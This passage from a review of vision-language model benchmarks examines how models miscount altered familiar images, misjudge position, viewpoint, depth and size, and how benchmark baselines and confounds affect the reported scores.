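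The researchers first checked that the models knew the originals by showing them 66 unaltered pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini all named and counted everything correctly. The table gives their average accuracy on the test pictures. The last column shows GPT-5, which the researchers tested later.

| Subject | Change | Five models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1% | 4.8% |
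| Logos | For example, a fourth stripe on the Adidas logo | 6.1% | 15.0% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.3% | 25.8% |
| Chess and xiangqi | One piece missing or replaced | 26.3% | 84.7% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.3% | 18.2% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4% | 18.2% |
| Optical illusions | Half changed so that the usual answer is wrong | 50.9% | 48.5% |
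| Average | | 17.05% | 30.7% |

Vo and colleagues highlight an average counting accuracy of 17.05%, but this includes the optical illusions, which are yes/no questions about things like whether two circles are the same size. Guessing on those would score 50%. On the six counting tasks alone, the original five models average 11.4% and GPT-5 averages 27.8%.

Across all seven tasks, 75.7% of the five models' answers would have been right for the familiar version. When asked "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" or its equivalent for the other subjects, the models were right about every unaltered picture but only 25% of the altered ones.

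The patterned grids show that an expectation can also come from the picture itself. The researchers invented the patterns, so the models couldn't have learned them in training. Even so, 56% of the wrong answers gave the number that would fit the pattern of the surrounding cells.

Not all of the errors come from expectation. The models scored 0.4% on the modified car logos, which are small, and 17.6% on the larger shoe logos. Go boards have 19 lines in each direction, which can be hard to count even without an expected answer. People with limited time scored between about 45% and 96%, so the changes weren't always obvious to them either. The animals are the clearest case of errors caused by expectation, because people could count the legs almost perfectly after two seconds.

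### Removing the background

Vo and colleagues suspected that the surroundings helped trigger the usual answer. They removed the backgrounds from their photographs of animals and logos, and removed or changed the familiar backgrounds in the drawn pictures. Accuracy more than doubled, from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of usual answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. Removing a background also removes distractions, which could explain part of the gain. But the large fall in usual answers suggests that recognising the familiar scene was an important cause of them.

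Printing the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above the picture had the opposite effect and lowered average accuracy by 4.5 points.

They also looked for the missing information inside a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, using a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity to show what information it contains. Using only the vectors from the image encoder, the probe could distinguish four-legged from five-legged animals 95.3% of the time. The complete model was right 49.7% of the time, no better than guessing, because it answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal.

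The researchers conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it. However, an image generator had added the leg to every five-legged animal, so the probe could have learned the easier task of recognising traces of the editing. The model was also weak at counting in general. It was only 65.5% accurate at telling four plain rectangles from five, a task where there is no usual number to bias the answer.

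### CounterCount's pairs

*CounterCount* separates expectation from counting ability more cleanly by using mostly small numbers and comparing each altered picture with its ordinary version. It has 554 pairs of pictures covering 379 subjects. In one pair, a rabbit has two ears in the ordinary picture and four in the altered one. The model has to choose the correct number from four options.

Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The human scores are based on the majority answer of 25 people for each picture, so an individual would probably score somewhat lower, but the extra parts were evidently easy to see.

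The main evidence that expectation caused the errors is which wrong answers the models chose. When they got an altered picture wrong, they chose the usual number 77% of the time, whereas random miscounting would have spread their errors across the three wrong options. When models had to write the count themselves, about 74% of their errors were still the usual number, so the multiple-choice format didn't create the pattern.

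On dots and photographs, models do best with small numbers and tend to report too few as the numbers grow. On these altered pictures, however, they fail at numbers they can otherwise count, and their wrong answers cluster on one predictable number. A correct answer about an ordinary dog is therefore weak evidence that a model counted. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the altered ones. Two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, did better on the altered pictures, at 64.6% and 62.1%.

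Both causes can affect the same picture. On the altered pictures, accuracy was 69% when the correct number was two, but fell to 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy did not fall this way on the ordinary pictures, presumably because the models could give the usual number however large it was.

Missing parts were harder than extra ones. Models gave the usual number of parts for 64–67% of the pictures with a part removed, such as an animal with three legs, but for 22–36% of those with parts added. This agrees with MissingBench-Verified, where models often overlooked missing parts. Accuracy also varied by subject and was 20% for insects and other bugs, 29% for mythical creatures and 82% for housing.

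The two studies disagree on whether larger models give the usual answer more often. Vo and colleagues found that the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL gave it 68% of the time, against 53% for the 7-billion version. They suggest that larger models have learned more about the world, which biases them more strongly towards the usual answer. In *CounterCount*, which tested newer models, the larger ones generally gave the usual answer less often, except for Gemma 3. Larger models may be more strongly biased but also better at using the picture, and which effect is greater could depend on the models and the test.

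### Weakening the expectation

Telling a model to look carefully helps only a little. In Vo and colleagues' test, telling models to ignore prior knowledge and answer from the picture raised the average by 1.9 points, and asking them to check their answers raised it by 2.7. *CounterCount* warned models that some images were digitally altered, which raised accuracy on the altered images by 4.3 points, to 53.8%.

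Labelled examples helped GPT-4.1 much more than o4-mini. When Vo and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 labelled pictures of a normal animal and a five-legged one, its accuracy on the animals rose from 9.5% to 25.3%. Accuracy reached 60.8% when they worded the labels more strongly and added a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. With the same help, o4-mini, a reasoning model, improved from 0.2% to only 8.3%. Some of its replies included doubts about whether the example labels were right.

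In *CounterCount*, models seem to give the usual answer because they recognise the subject in the picture, rather than because they read its name. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, a much smaller gain than Vo and colleagues got by removing backgrounds. One reason may be that the unblurred parts still identified the subject, since a feather or a paw is often enough to recognise an animal.

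Accuracy also depended on where the models directed their attention. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly, its attention to the counted parts was 35% higher than when it was wrong. Artificially increasing the attention to those parts raised accuracy by 3.3 points on average across the 14 open models. The researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model, so 3.3 points is closer to the method's best case than to the gain a user should expect.

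Evidence on whether longer reasoning helps is mixed. Vo and colleagues sorted the answers of o3, o4-mini and Grok 4 by how much reasoning the models had produced, which for o3 was none on 36% of the questions. As reasoning grew longer, accuracy rose to about 40% and then fell, while the usual answer became steadily less common. They attribute the fall to overthinking. However, the length of reasoning was left to the models, and they may have reasoned longest about the hardest pictures, which would produce the same pattern. *CounterCount* avoids this problem by running the same four models with reasoning on and off, and found that turning it on raised accuracy on the altered pictures by 3.8 points.

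Models trained to point at objects did much better on the animals. Moondream-2B, which has only two billion parameters, always located the legs before giving a number and was right 74.4% of the time. Pointing was optional for Molmo-72B, which scored 48.9% overall but 90.1% on the questions where it pointed.

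## Where objects are

A question about position can concern the picture frame (is the kite in the top-left corner?), two objects in the flat image (is the elephant to the left of the zebra?) or the three-dimensional scene (is the ball behind the car, or on a particular person's left?). SPEC tests the first two kinds but not the third, and the four models in its 2023 results scored close to chance on both. Newer generative models make few mistakes about left and right in simple photographs, but they still often make mistakes about depth and about other people's viewpoints.

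### Position in the frame

The CIVET benchmark places one drawn shape on a 9 × 9 grid and tests whether models can identify which of nine regions contains it. Rizzoli and colleagues tested CLIP and four generative models from 2024, then repeated the test with three animals from photographs.

| Model | Drawn shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo 7B | 62% | 53% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 61% | 52% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 47% | 51% |
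| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 42% | 37% |
| CLIP | 14% | 15% |
| Chance | 11% | 11% |

CLIP recognised the objects, naming their shape and colour correctly 95% of the time, but could not match them to a phrase such as "top left". LLaVA-NeXT uses CLIP's image encoder but did much better, possibly because its language model isn't limited to CLIP's single image vector.

People scored 73%, but they were tested only on a yellow star, while the models were tested on many shapes and colours, so the comparison is loose. Most of the human errors were disagreements with the answer key about how wide the "center" is. Disagreement about words doesn't explain most of Qwen2-VL's errors. It rarely confused left with right, but it often described objects halfway up the side of the picture as being at the top or bottom.

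Results for newer models on a similar test are scarce. In *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains*, Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025) tested LLaVA-OneVision 8B, which scored 67% on drawn shapes but only 45% on COCO photographs. After training on about 1,300 drawn scenes, all five models scored at least 96% on shapes with new colours. The best score on the photographs was then 65%, so learning the nine regions on a black background did not fully prepare the models to locate objects in photographs.

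*Lost in Space?* includes the closest test of a stronger model, with questions about whether an object in an indoor photograph is at the left, right, top or bottom. GPT-5 scored 84.8% and Qwen3-VL-32B 85.3%, compared with 25% by chance. Some of the missing 15% may be due to ambiguous questions rather than model errors, since an object in a corner could fit two of these answers and there is no human score for comparison.

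Position can also affect how well a model recognises other properties. In CIVET, LLaVA-NeXT 13B named the shape correctly in almost every cell of the lower part of the picture, but only 83% and 90% of the time in the two top corners. Its accuracy at telling matte from glossy objects was 81% near the centre and as low as 45% towards the corners. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) examines a similar bias in CLIP models by comparing accuracy for an object in the central cell of a grid with accuracy for the same object, at the same size, in the outer ring.

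### Left, right, on and under

In 2023, Kamath and colleagues tested 18 models on What'sUp, their set of staged photographs of household objects, and on two sets of ordinary photographs. The models had to choose between captions that differed only in the preposition. On the staged photographs, they scored between 24.1% and 47.8%, and guessing would score 25%. Two versions of CLIP scored 31.0% and 26.1%.

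The researchers highlighted the 56% that a version of BLIP fine-tuned on question answering averaged over the three sets of photographs, because the same model came close to human accuracy on VQAv2, a general question-answering benchmark. BLIP scored 47.8% on the staged photographs and about 60% on the other two sets, where guessing would score 50%. The best model, a version of X-VLM, averaged 60.4% over the three sets, compared with 41.7% for guessing and 98.8% for people. It was trained with boxes around objects, while most of the others learned only from whole images and captions, which rarely contain prepositions of place.

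Some models chose the same one or two prepositions for nearly every photograph. Kamath and colleagues also looked for a general concept of "under" in CLIP's image vectors. They took the vector for a mug on a table, subtracted the one for a mug under the table, and added the one for a bowl under the table. If the vectors represented position consistently, the result would be closest to the vector for a bowl on the table. This happened 9% of the time. The same arithmetic with colours, which should turn a yellow bowl into a red one, worked 61% of the time. The 9% is below chance for the four positions, probably because the result still resembled the vector for the bowl under the table.

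*Lost in Space?* repeated the tests with newer models in 2026. The table includes BLIP-2, one of the original 18 models, for comparison.

| Model | Staged photographs | COCO photographs | GQA photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 37.6% | 53.0% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4o | 72.8% | 63.3% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 81.5% | 90.0% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 99.4% | 87.2% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5 | 99.5% | 96.8% | 97.9% |
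| People | 100% | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| Chance | 25% | 50% | 50% |

A stricter score gives credit only if a model is right about all four arrangements of the same two objects. On the tabletop photographs, GPT-5 passed 98.0% of these sets of four. GPT-4o was right about 62.7% of the individual photographs but passed only 5.9% of the sets, and BLIP-2 passed none.

*Lost in Space?* concludes that reading basic spatial relations in a single image is largely a solved problem. That is fair for the task in the table, which shows one or two prominent objects from the camera's position and offers two or four possible answers. The conclusion doesn't cover small objects, since the COCO and GQA sets include only objects that fill at least 3% of the image. It also doesn't cover other ways of asking, which greatly changed smaller models' scores in TableTest. The photographs have been public since 2023, so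 newer models may also have seen them in training.

The paper's own indoor scenes have new labels and more clutter. The task was to identify whether one object was to the left of, to the right of, above, below, in front of or behind another. GPT-5 scored 87.0%, Qwen3-VL-32B 76.0% and GPT-4o 55.8%, where chance is 16.7%. Again there is no human score, and more than one answer can be true because an object can be both to the left of another and behind it. Unusual arrangements can cause larger drops, as they did for Qwen3-VL 32B in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*.

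CIVET requires finer distinctions between the positions of two shapes. The model chooses among eight answers, including "directly above" for shapes in the same column and "above left" for shapes in different rows and columns. Rizzoli and colleagues report 46% for Qwen2-VL, 38% for LLaVA-NeXT 13B, 24% for both Molmo and LLaVA-NeXT 7B, and 20% for CLIP, against a chance level of 13%.

20% is a better baseline than 13%, because the eight answers are not equally common. The scenes include every possible pair of cells, and each of the four diagonal answers is correct for a fifth of them. A model that always answered "above left" would score 20%. CLIP seems to have done this, since it scored zero on each of the other seven answers. Molmo and LLaVA-NeXT 7B scored barely above 20%. Qwen2-VL did clearly better, but it was poor at recognising shapes that were exactly in line. A person might say "above"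 even if the shapes were slightly out of line, but the researchers did not test people on this task.

### Whose left?

All these tests use the camera's viewpoint, but in ordinary speech "left" can also be relative to a person or object in the scene. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a picture with a ball, a car and a woman. From the camera's viewpoint, the ball is behind the car. From the woman's viewpoint, it is to the left of the car, and from the car's viewpoint, it is to the right.

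Linguists call such a system of directions a frame of reference. Stephen Levinson distinguished three main types:

- An **absolute** frame uses fixed directions, such as north and south.
- An **intrinsic** frame uses an object's own front and sides, as in "on the car's right".
- A **relative** frame uses the position of a viewer, who may be the speaker or someone else.

Languages also differ in how they apply a relative frame to objects without a front. Suppose one ball is further from the speaker than another. English speakers usually treat the nearer ball as if it faced them, so the further one is "behind" it. Hausa speakers typically treat the nearer ball as facing the same way as the speaker, so the further one is "in front" of it. Tamil speakers may turn the whole frame around, so that the further ball is "behind" the nearer one, but a ball on the speaker's right is to the other ball's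 "left".

To find out which frames models use, Lee and colleagues moved a ball around another object in steps of 10° and asked yes/no questions such as "Is the ball to the left of the car?" Most of the nine models answered from the camera's viewpoint and followed the English convention. GPT-4o followed the English convention even when the questions were in Hausa or Tamil. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) cites other studies that also found a preference for the camera's viewpoint when the question doesn't specify one.

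That preference is reasonable when an English question is ambiguous, but the models mostly kept to it even when the question named another viewpoint. GPT-4o scored 78.3% when asked about the camera's viewpoint but averaged only about 51% when asked about the woman's or the object's. Guessing would score about 50%.

*Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how the errors depend on the angle between two viewpoints. Each picture shows a room from above, with a person, a number or letter on the floor, and an arrow showing which way the person is facing. The model has to say whether the symbol is on the person's left or right. GPT-4o was correct 78% of the time when the person faced roughly the same way as the viewer, and 19% when they faced roughly opposite ways. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model must usually have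 answered from the viewer's perspective instead of the person's.

The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini avoided that collapse, but o3 never scored above 66% in any range of angles. Some errors may have come from misjudging which way the person faced, which the models also found hard. In another task from the study, a "director" on the far side of a grid asks for an object, such as the leftmost one "from my point of view". Models had particular trouble with left and right from the director's side, even when the researchers drew the grid with text characters, so poor vision can't be the only cause.

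A larger study found a similar preference for the camera's view, although it tested how things look, not where they are. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed 103 models a card with characters such as "81" and asked what a toy monkey on the other side could see. The expected answer for "81" was "18". On average, the models chose the expected answer 9% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and about three quarters of their answers matched the camera's view. However, the expected answers are the characters turned upside down, and the study describes the card as standing upright. Someone behind an upright card would see its back, so the low accuracy is difficult to interpret.

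These studies mostly used models from 2025 or earlier, but later results suggest that the difficulty persists. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 61.0% on a broad set of spatial tasks, compared with 87.8% for people. The gap between people and the best model was largest on the perspective tasks, at 51 points. *Contextual Observer Grounding* (Shirasaka, Zhang and Bisk, 2026) gave models several views of a 3D scene and a sentence from a speaker in it. The models had difficulty finding the object the speaker meant, even when the speaker's viewpoint was made explicit. Breaking the reasoning into explicit steps improved the results.

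Everyday descriptions of position often leave out the viewpoint, as Chen and Wei (2026) point out in *AlloEgo-VLM*, so a test can mark a sensible answer wrong. Some newer benchmarks therefore specify the viewpoint. In *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (2026), the model gives the direction from one object to another when no photograph shows both. Some questions set the viewpoint by the first camera's orientation. Others set it by the front of one of the objects, and these use only objects with a recognisable front.

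### Depth

GPT-5 correctly answered almost all of the What'sUp photographs that test "in front of" and "behind". But on a tabletop seen from above, the further object is usually also higher in the picture, so a model could learn to label an object "behind" from its height in the picture, without estimating distance.

*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tests whether models rely on clues in the flat picture to judge where objects are. The models saw computer-drawn scenes of solid shapes on a flat floor and judged statements as true or false, for example that two objects touch or that one stands between two others. Each relation has its own clue. If the outlines of two objects meet, for instance, the objects probably touch, but one could be far behind the other. The clue is wrong for exactly half of the statements, so a model that relied on it completely would score 50%.

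Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored between 76% and 86% with low reasoning effort. Their accuracy was 18 to 37 points lower when the clue was misleading. At medium difficulty, GPT-5.5 was right 96.0% of the time when the clue was right and 61.0% when it was wrong. Some of the misleading scenes were also harder for other reasons, such as a third object hiding the point where two others touched. This problem affected the "touching" and "between" statements, and the difference was 7 to 29 points without them.

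The same models answered 99–100% of the statements correctly when Dan gave them the objects' floor coordinates and a definition of each relation. They could therefore reason about the layout once they had it, and their difficulty was working it out from the picture.

The top-down maps that the models drew of the scenes support this explanation. The maps mostly put the objects in the right order of distance but made the distances too short. Dan scored the maps on a scale where 0 is a copy of the flat picture and 1 is the true layout. Opus 5.5 scored about 0.6, close to what vision studies have found for people looking at real scenes. GPT-5.5 scored −0.01 on medium scenes and 0.12 on hard ones, so its maps were nearly copies of the picture.

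### Crowded scenes

The average picture in *SpatiaLab* has 21 objects, 12 of them partly hidden. The table shows the best score in each category when models chose from four options, and GPT-5-mini's score when it had to write its own answer.

| Category | Best model, four options | People, four options | GPT-5-mini, no options | People, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative position | 66.0% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 69.8% |
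| Depth and hidden objects | 58.3% | 74.1% | 34.8% | 50.2% |
| Orientation | 60.4% | 91.6% | 37.1% | 70.3% |
| Finding a route | 56.5% | 87.8% | 37.1% | 62.9% |

These results don't include GPT-5, but they do include Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which was also tested on What'sUp. It scored about 97% on What'sUp's staged photographs and 54.3% on *SpatiaLab*'s questions about relative position, even though guessing would score 25% on both. Human accuracy fell much less, from 100% to 91.5%. The questions also differ, since many in *SpatiaLab* require several steps, such as finding an object to the left of something that is behind something else. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the drop is due to clutter and how much to longer reasoning.

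People did worst on the questions about depth and hidden objects, so the models' scores there are weaker evidence of a failure than their scores on orientation.

### When the camera moves

The main experiment in *Lost in Space?* uses two photographs of the same room taken from different positions. The model has to identify how the camera moved between them, for example whether it moved left while turning right, or moved right while turning left. Both photographs have the same object near the centre. Moving the camera left shifts the object to the right, and turning the camera right shifts it back. The object's position in the frame therefore gives little information about the camera's movement, so the model has to compare how nearer and further things have shifted.

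The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two possible answers. Guessing gives about 0.5. GPT-5 scored 0.66 on one collection of rooms and 0.64 on another, while the other models mostly scored 0.5 or lower. People scored 0.91 on a sample of 40 pairs. LoFTR, a specialised system that matches points between photographs, scored 0.99 and 0.92.

Swapping the two photographs reverses the correct answer, so a consistent model would reverse its answer too, even if its first answer was wrong. GPT-5 reversed its answer for 59.7% of the pairs, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

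Models did much better when the camera made only one kind of movement. GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-32B both averaged 0.90, but GPT-5 scored 0.47 and Qwen3-VL-32B 0.57 when the camera tilted sideways, which rotates the whole picture. The best models did well when the camera moved towards or away from the scene, although *Lost in Space?* describes this as another weakness of the models. GPT-5 scored 0.94 and Qwen3-VL-32B 0.87, but there were only 53 such pairs.

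Another experiment tested whether models could tell how an object's position had changed between the two photographs. GPT-5 scored 0.58, compared with about 0.28 by chance, and naming the object in the question didn't help. When the prompt described how the object had moved and explained that the camera must have moved the opposite way, GPT-5 was almost always right about the camera's movement, but it could have answered from the text alone.

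## How large objects are

A question about an object's size can have more than one correct answer, because "size" has several meanings. Suppose a photograph shows a child's bicycle 4 metres from the camera and a car 45 metres away, both from the side. The bicycle is 1.2 metres long and the car is 4.5 metres long. An object's length in the picture depends on its real length L and its distance Z:

length in picture = f × L / Z

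Here f is the focal length of the lens. The bicycle's length in the picture is 0.3f and the car's is 0.1f. If f equals the width of the picture, the bicycle spans 30% of the width and the car 10%.

| Meaning of size | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the image | How much of the picture's width does the bicycle span? | 30% |
| Size compared with another object in the image | Which takes up more of the picture? | The bicycle |
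| Real size | Which is larger in real life? | The car |
| Size for its kind | Is this a large bicycle? | No, it is a child's bicycle |

The question "Is the bicycle larger than the car?" could be about sizes in the picture or in real life. If the bicycle takes up more of the picture, the answer would be "yes" under SPEC's rules, which compare areas in the picture, but "no" under CLEVR's, which label size regardless of distance. A model can also get the real sizes right without using the picture, because cars are nearly always larger than bicycles.

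### Two shapes on a grid

CIVET's drawings have no depth, so an object's size in the image can't conflict with its real size. To test relative size, Rizzoli and colleagues reused the star-and-triangle layouts from their relative-position test, making each shape either regular-sized or small, which gave 25,920 scenes. The model had to say whether one shape was smaller than, larger than or the same size as the other.

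| Model | Accuracy | F1, "smaller" | F1, "same" | F1, "larger" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 54% | 57% | 47% | 61% |
| CLIP | 49% | 17% | 66% | 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 33% | 45% | 0% | 42% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 30% | 41% | 0% | 38% |
| Molmo 7B | 30% | 42% | 0% | 33% |

Only Qwen2-VL and CLIP beat 33%, which Rizzoli and colleagues give as the chance level. But the three answers are not equally common. The two shapes are the same size in two of the four combinations of regular and small, so a model that always answered "same" would score 50%. CLIP seems to have answered "same" almost every time, and Qwen2-VL scored only four points higher.

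The other three models never correctly answered "same", so all their correct answers came from the half of the scenes where the sizes differed. They answered 60–66% of those scenes correctly, compared with the 50% expected from choosing between "smaller" and "larger" at random. So they had a little information about size, even though their overall scores were no better than chance.

Rizzoli and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two sizes, so their test can't show how large a difference has to be before a model notices it. *Vision-Language Models Can't See the Obvious* (2025) varied how much one object differed from the rest and asked two models to find it. The models' scores fell as the odd object's area got closer to that of the others, but showed no similar drop for colour or orientation.

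The answer "same" is also questionable for a star and a triangle, which can have the same width and height but different areas. The researchers didn't test people on this task, so it is unclear how often people would agree with the answer key. Some errors may come from how the question identifies the objects. In another CIVET task, the LLaVA-NeXT models rarely found the object closest to the triangle, although they recognised single triangles almost perfectly.

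### Size and height as clues to distance

To work out an object's real size from a photograph, a model needs some idea of its distance. Two common clues in the picture are that nearer objects usually look larger and appear lower in the frame. If the camera is at height H above flat ground, a point on the ground at distance Z appears f × H / Z below the horizon. For a camera 1.2 metres up, the bicycle's wheels are 0.3f below the horizon and the car's are about 0.03f below it. Both clues correctly suggest that the bicycle is nearer.

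In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested how much models depend on these clues. They asked about distance rather than size, but a model that misjudges an object's distance is also likely to misjudge its real size, unless it has learned the object's usual size.

They first checked two existing benchmarks of photographs to see whether the further object was higher in the picture. In EmbSpatial-Bench, it was higher in 80.9% of the distance questions and lower in 10.7%, and in the rest the heights were too similar to classify. A model could therefore do well by choosing the higher object as the further one. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 73.3% when this clue was right and 41.7% when it was wrong. The gap was smaller on CV-Bench-3D, where the model scored 98.1% and 90.8%.

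Photographs contain many other clues, so Min and colleagues built SpatialTunnel, a set of computer-generated pictures of a square corridor. Objects can be on the floor, walls or ceiling, so height in the picture does not indicate distance. Two objects stay at fixed distances while each moves through 16 positions around the corridor. This gives 256 arrangements, each drawn 12 times with different shapes, colours, sizes and lighting, making 3,072 images.

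Each image has four yes/no questions about which object is closer or further. Two have the answer "yes" and two "no". The researchers scored the probability that a model gave to the right answer:

p = σ(ℓ_Yes − ℓ_No)

v = p if the answer is "yes", and 1 − p if it is "no"

The ℓ values are the model's raw scores for "Yes" and "No" as the first word of its answer, and σ converts their difference into a probability. The height bias is the average v when the further object is higher minus the average v when it is lower. A model whose answers didn't depend on height would have a bias of about zero.

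A second set of images tests the size clue. The two objects stay at the same distances while the further one grows from 0.1 to 0.3 units and the nearer one shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1. The size bias is the average v at the start of this range minus the average v at the end, where the further object looks much larger than the nearer one.

| Model | Average v, height test | Height bias | Average v, size test | Size bias |
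|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.570 | 0.416 | 0.510 | −0.008 |
| Molmo-7B | 0.528 | 0.078 | 0.589 | 0.057 |
| Molmo-7B, extra training | 0.666 | 0.073 | 0.801 | 0.246 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B | 0.488 | 0.033 | 0.515 | 0.043 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B, extra training | 0.812 | 0.127 | 0.828 | 0.207 |
| RoboRefer-2B | 0.793 | 0.046 | 0.804 | 0.061 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.908 | 0.068 | not reported | not reported |

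Qwen2.5-VL-3B relied heavily on height. Its size bias was close to zero only because it scored near chance on the size test regardless of the sizes. NVILA-Lite-2B's biases were small for the same reason.

The extra training on two million examples about spatial relations made Molmo and NVILA more accurate on average but also more dependent on size. The trained Molmo's score fell from 0.888 to 0.643 as the further object grew. RoboRefer, a robotics model built on NVILA and trained on more than 20 million examples, was about as accurate as the trained Molmo and NVILA on the size test but had a much smaller bias.

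Min and colleagues could score only the final answers of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and only on the height test. GPT-5.2 was right 67.3% of the time when the further object was higher and 55.2% when it was lower. With reasoning turned on, it scored 98.0% and 92.2% in the same two cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.5% and 93.3%, so it showed no bias in the expected direction.

The researchers also looked for the height bias in the models' internal activity. They asked a question such as "Is A to the left or right of B?", swapped the two objects and took the difference between the model's internal vectors for the two versions. Averaging these differences over many pictures gives a direction for each relation, such as "above" or "far". They then measured how similar the directions for height were to those for distance:

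¼ [cos(above, far) + cos(below, close) − cos(above, close) − cos(below, far)]

A value of zero means that height and distance are independent. All 16 model versions had positive values, from 0.28 to 0.61. The original Molmo had the lowest value but was much less accurate than RoboRefer, so a low value alone doesn't mean that a model judges distance well. A better predictor was how consistently the differences for distance pointed the same way. On two benchmarks of photographs, this consistency correlated with accuracy on questions where height was misleading (0.76 and 0.80).

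### Which clue is stronger?

In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) tested the two clues, size and height, separately in eleven models. In their computer-made rooms, the nearer object is either larger and lower, smaller with height giving no clue, or higher with size giving no clue. They also selected photographs with similar combinations, using a depth sensor to determine which object was nearer. Each cell gives accuracy on the rooms and then on the photographs, where guessing would score 50%.

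| Model | Both clues right | Size misleading | Height misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.2% / 89.2% | 34.6% / 75.6% | 45.0% / 69.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.6% / 86.9% | 32.6% / 64.1% | 46.8% / 52.8% |
| InternVL3-38B | 98.4% / 87.5% | 39.0% / 70.8% | 24.2% / 63.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 98.6% / 86.2% | 42.0% / 53.1% | 7.4% / 46.5% |

Scores far below 50% mean that the models were following the misleading clue rather than guessing. Misleading height caused the larger drop in eight of the eleven models, possibly because height is the more reliable clue in photographs. The lower object was nearer in 76.3% of the pairs with a clear difference in height, while the larger object was nearer in 58.1% of the pairs with a clear difference in size.

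The drops were smaller on photographs, where the conflicts are less extreme and other clues can help. The models also had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. GPT-5.2's improvement on SpatialTunnel suggests that reasoning could reduce these errors, but Zou and Marttinen did not test that model.

### Size at different distances

People see a car as staying the same size as it drives away, although its image in the eye shrinks. Psychologists call this size constancy. *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 155 models on 236 tasks about the constancy of size, shape and colour. Most tasks use photographs or videos, and some come from classic psychology experiments.

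The models averaged 58.4% on size, 58.8% on colour and 72.3% on shape. OpenAI's o1 scored highest on size, at 92.9%, followed by Qwen2.5-VL-72B at about 90%. GPT-4o scored 84.0%. On average, a model with ten times as many parameters scored about 13 points higher on size, but parameter count explained only 31% of the variation between models.

These scores don't prove that the strongest models work out real size from distance, since a model might instead rely on the learned fact that cars don't shrink. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the models have real constancy or have learned common patterns from their training data. The study gives no human score, and the models it tested date from early 2025 or before.

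### The height of towers

*Understanding Depth and Height Perception in Large Visual-Language Models*, by Azad, Jain and colleagues, presents GeoMeter, a benchmark that tests whether models can put objects in order of depth or height. Its images are flat drawings and computer-made 3D scenes, each with three or five objects. For height, the objects are towers of four blocks. Some towers stand on a raised step that doesn't count towards their height, so the tower that reaches highest in the picture isn't always the tallest.

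GPT-4o had the best average of the 18 models on multiple-choice questions, at 34.7%, compared with 90.8% for people. It did much worse on height than on depth:

| Question format | Depth, flat / 3D | Height, flat / 3D |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 44% / 52% | 18% / 25% |
| True or false | 60% / 55% | 54% / 49% |

Azad and colleagues conclude that height is harder than depth for models, especially when objects are stacked. The multiple-choice scores probably exaggerate the difference, because three towers can be ordered in six ways and five towers in 120, while one sample depth question has only two objects to order. On the true-or-false questions, where guessing gives 50% however many objects are shown, GPT-4o's depth and height scores were only about six points apart. Its height scores were close to guessing in both formats. All the models in the study are from 2024 or earlier.

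### Comparing real objects in 2026

The best evidence on current models comes from *CompareBench* (Cai, 2025), a benchmark whose latest results include models from 2026. Each of its 200 geometric questions shows a photograph with four labelled objects or points and asks which has, for example, the greatest length, height or thickness. In another 600 questions, the model compares the number of objects in four pictures. Guessing would score 25% on both sets.

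| Model | Size comparisons | Count comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.5% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.5% | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.5% | 75.8% |
| People | 98.0% | 99.0% |

All nine models in the study scored lower on size than on count. With 200 questions, each size score has a margin of error of about five or six points, so the order of the top four is uncertain. A common error was confusing an object's length with its height.

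Cai doesn't separate photographs in which the largest object also looks largest from those in which it doesn't. The scores therefore can't show how often the models compared the objects' real sizes rather than their sizes in the picture.

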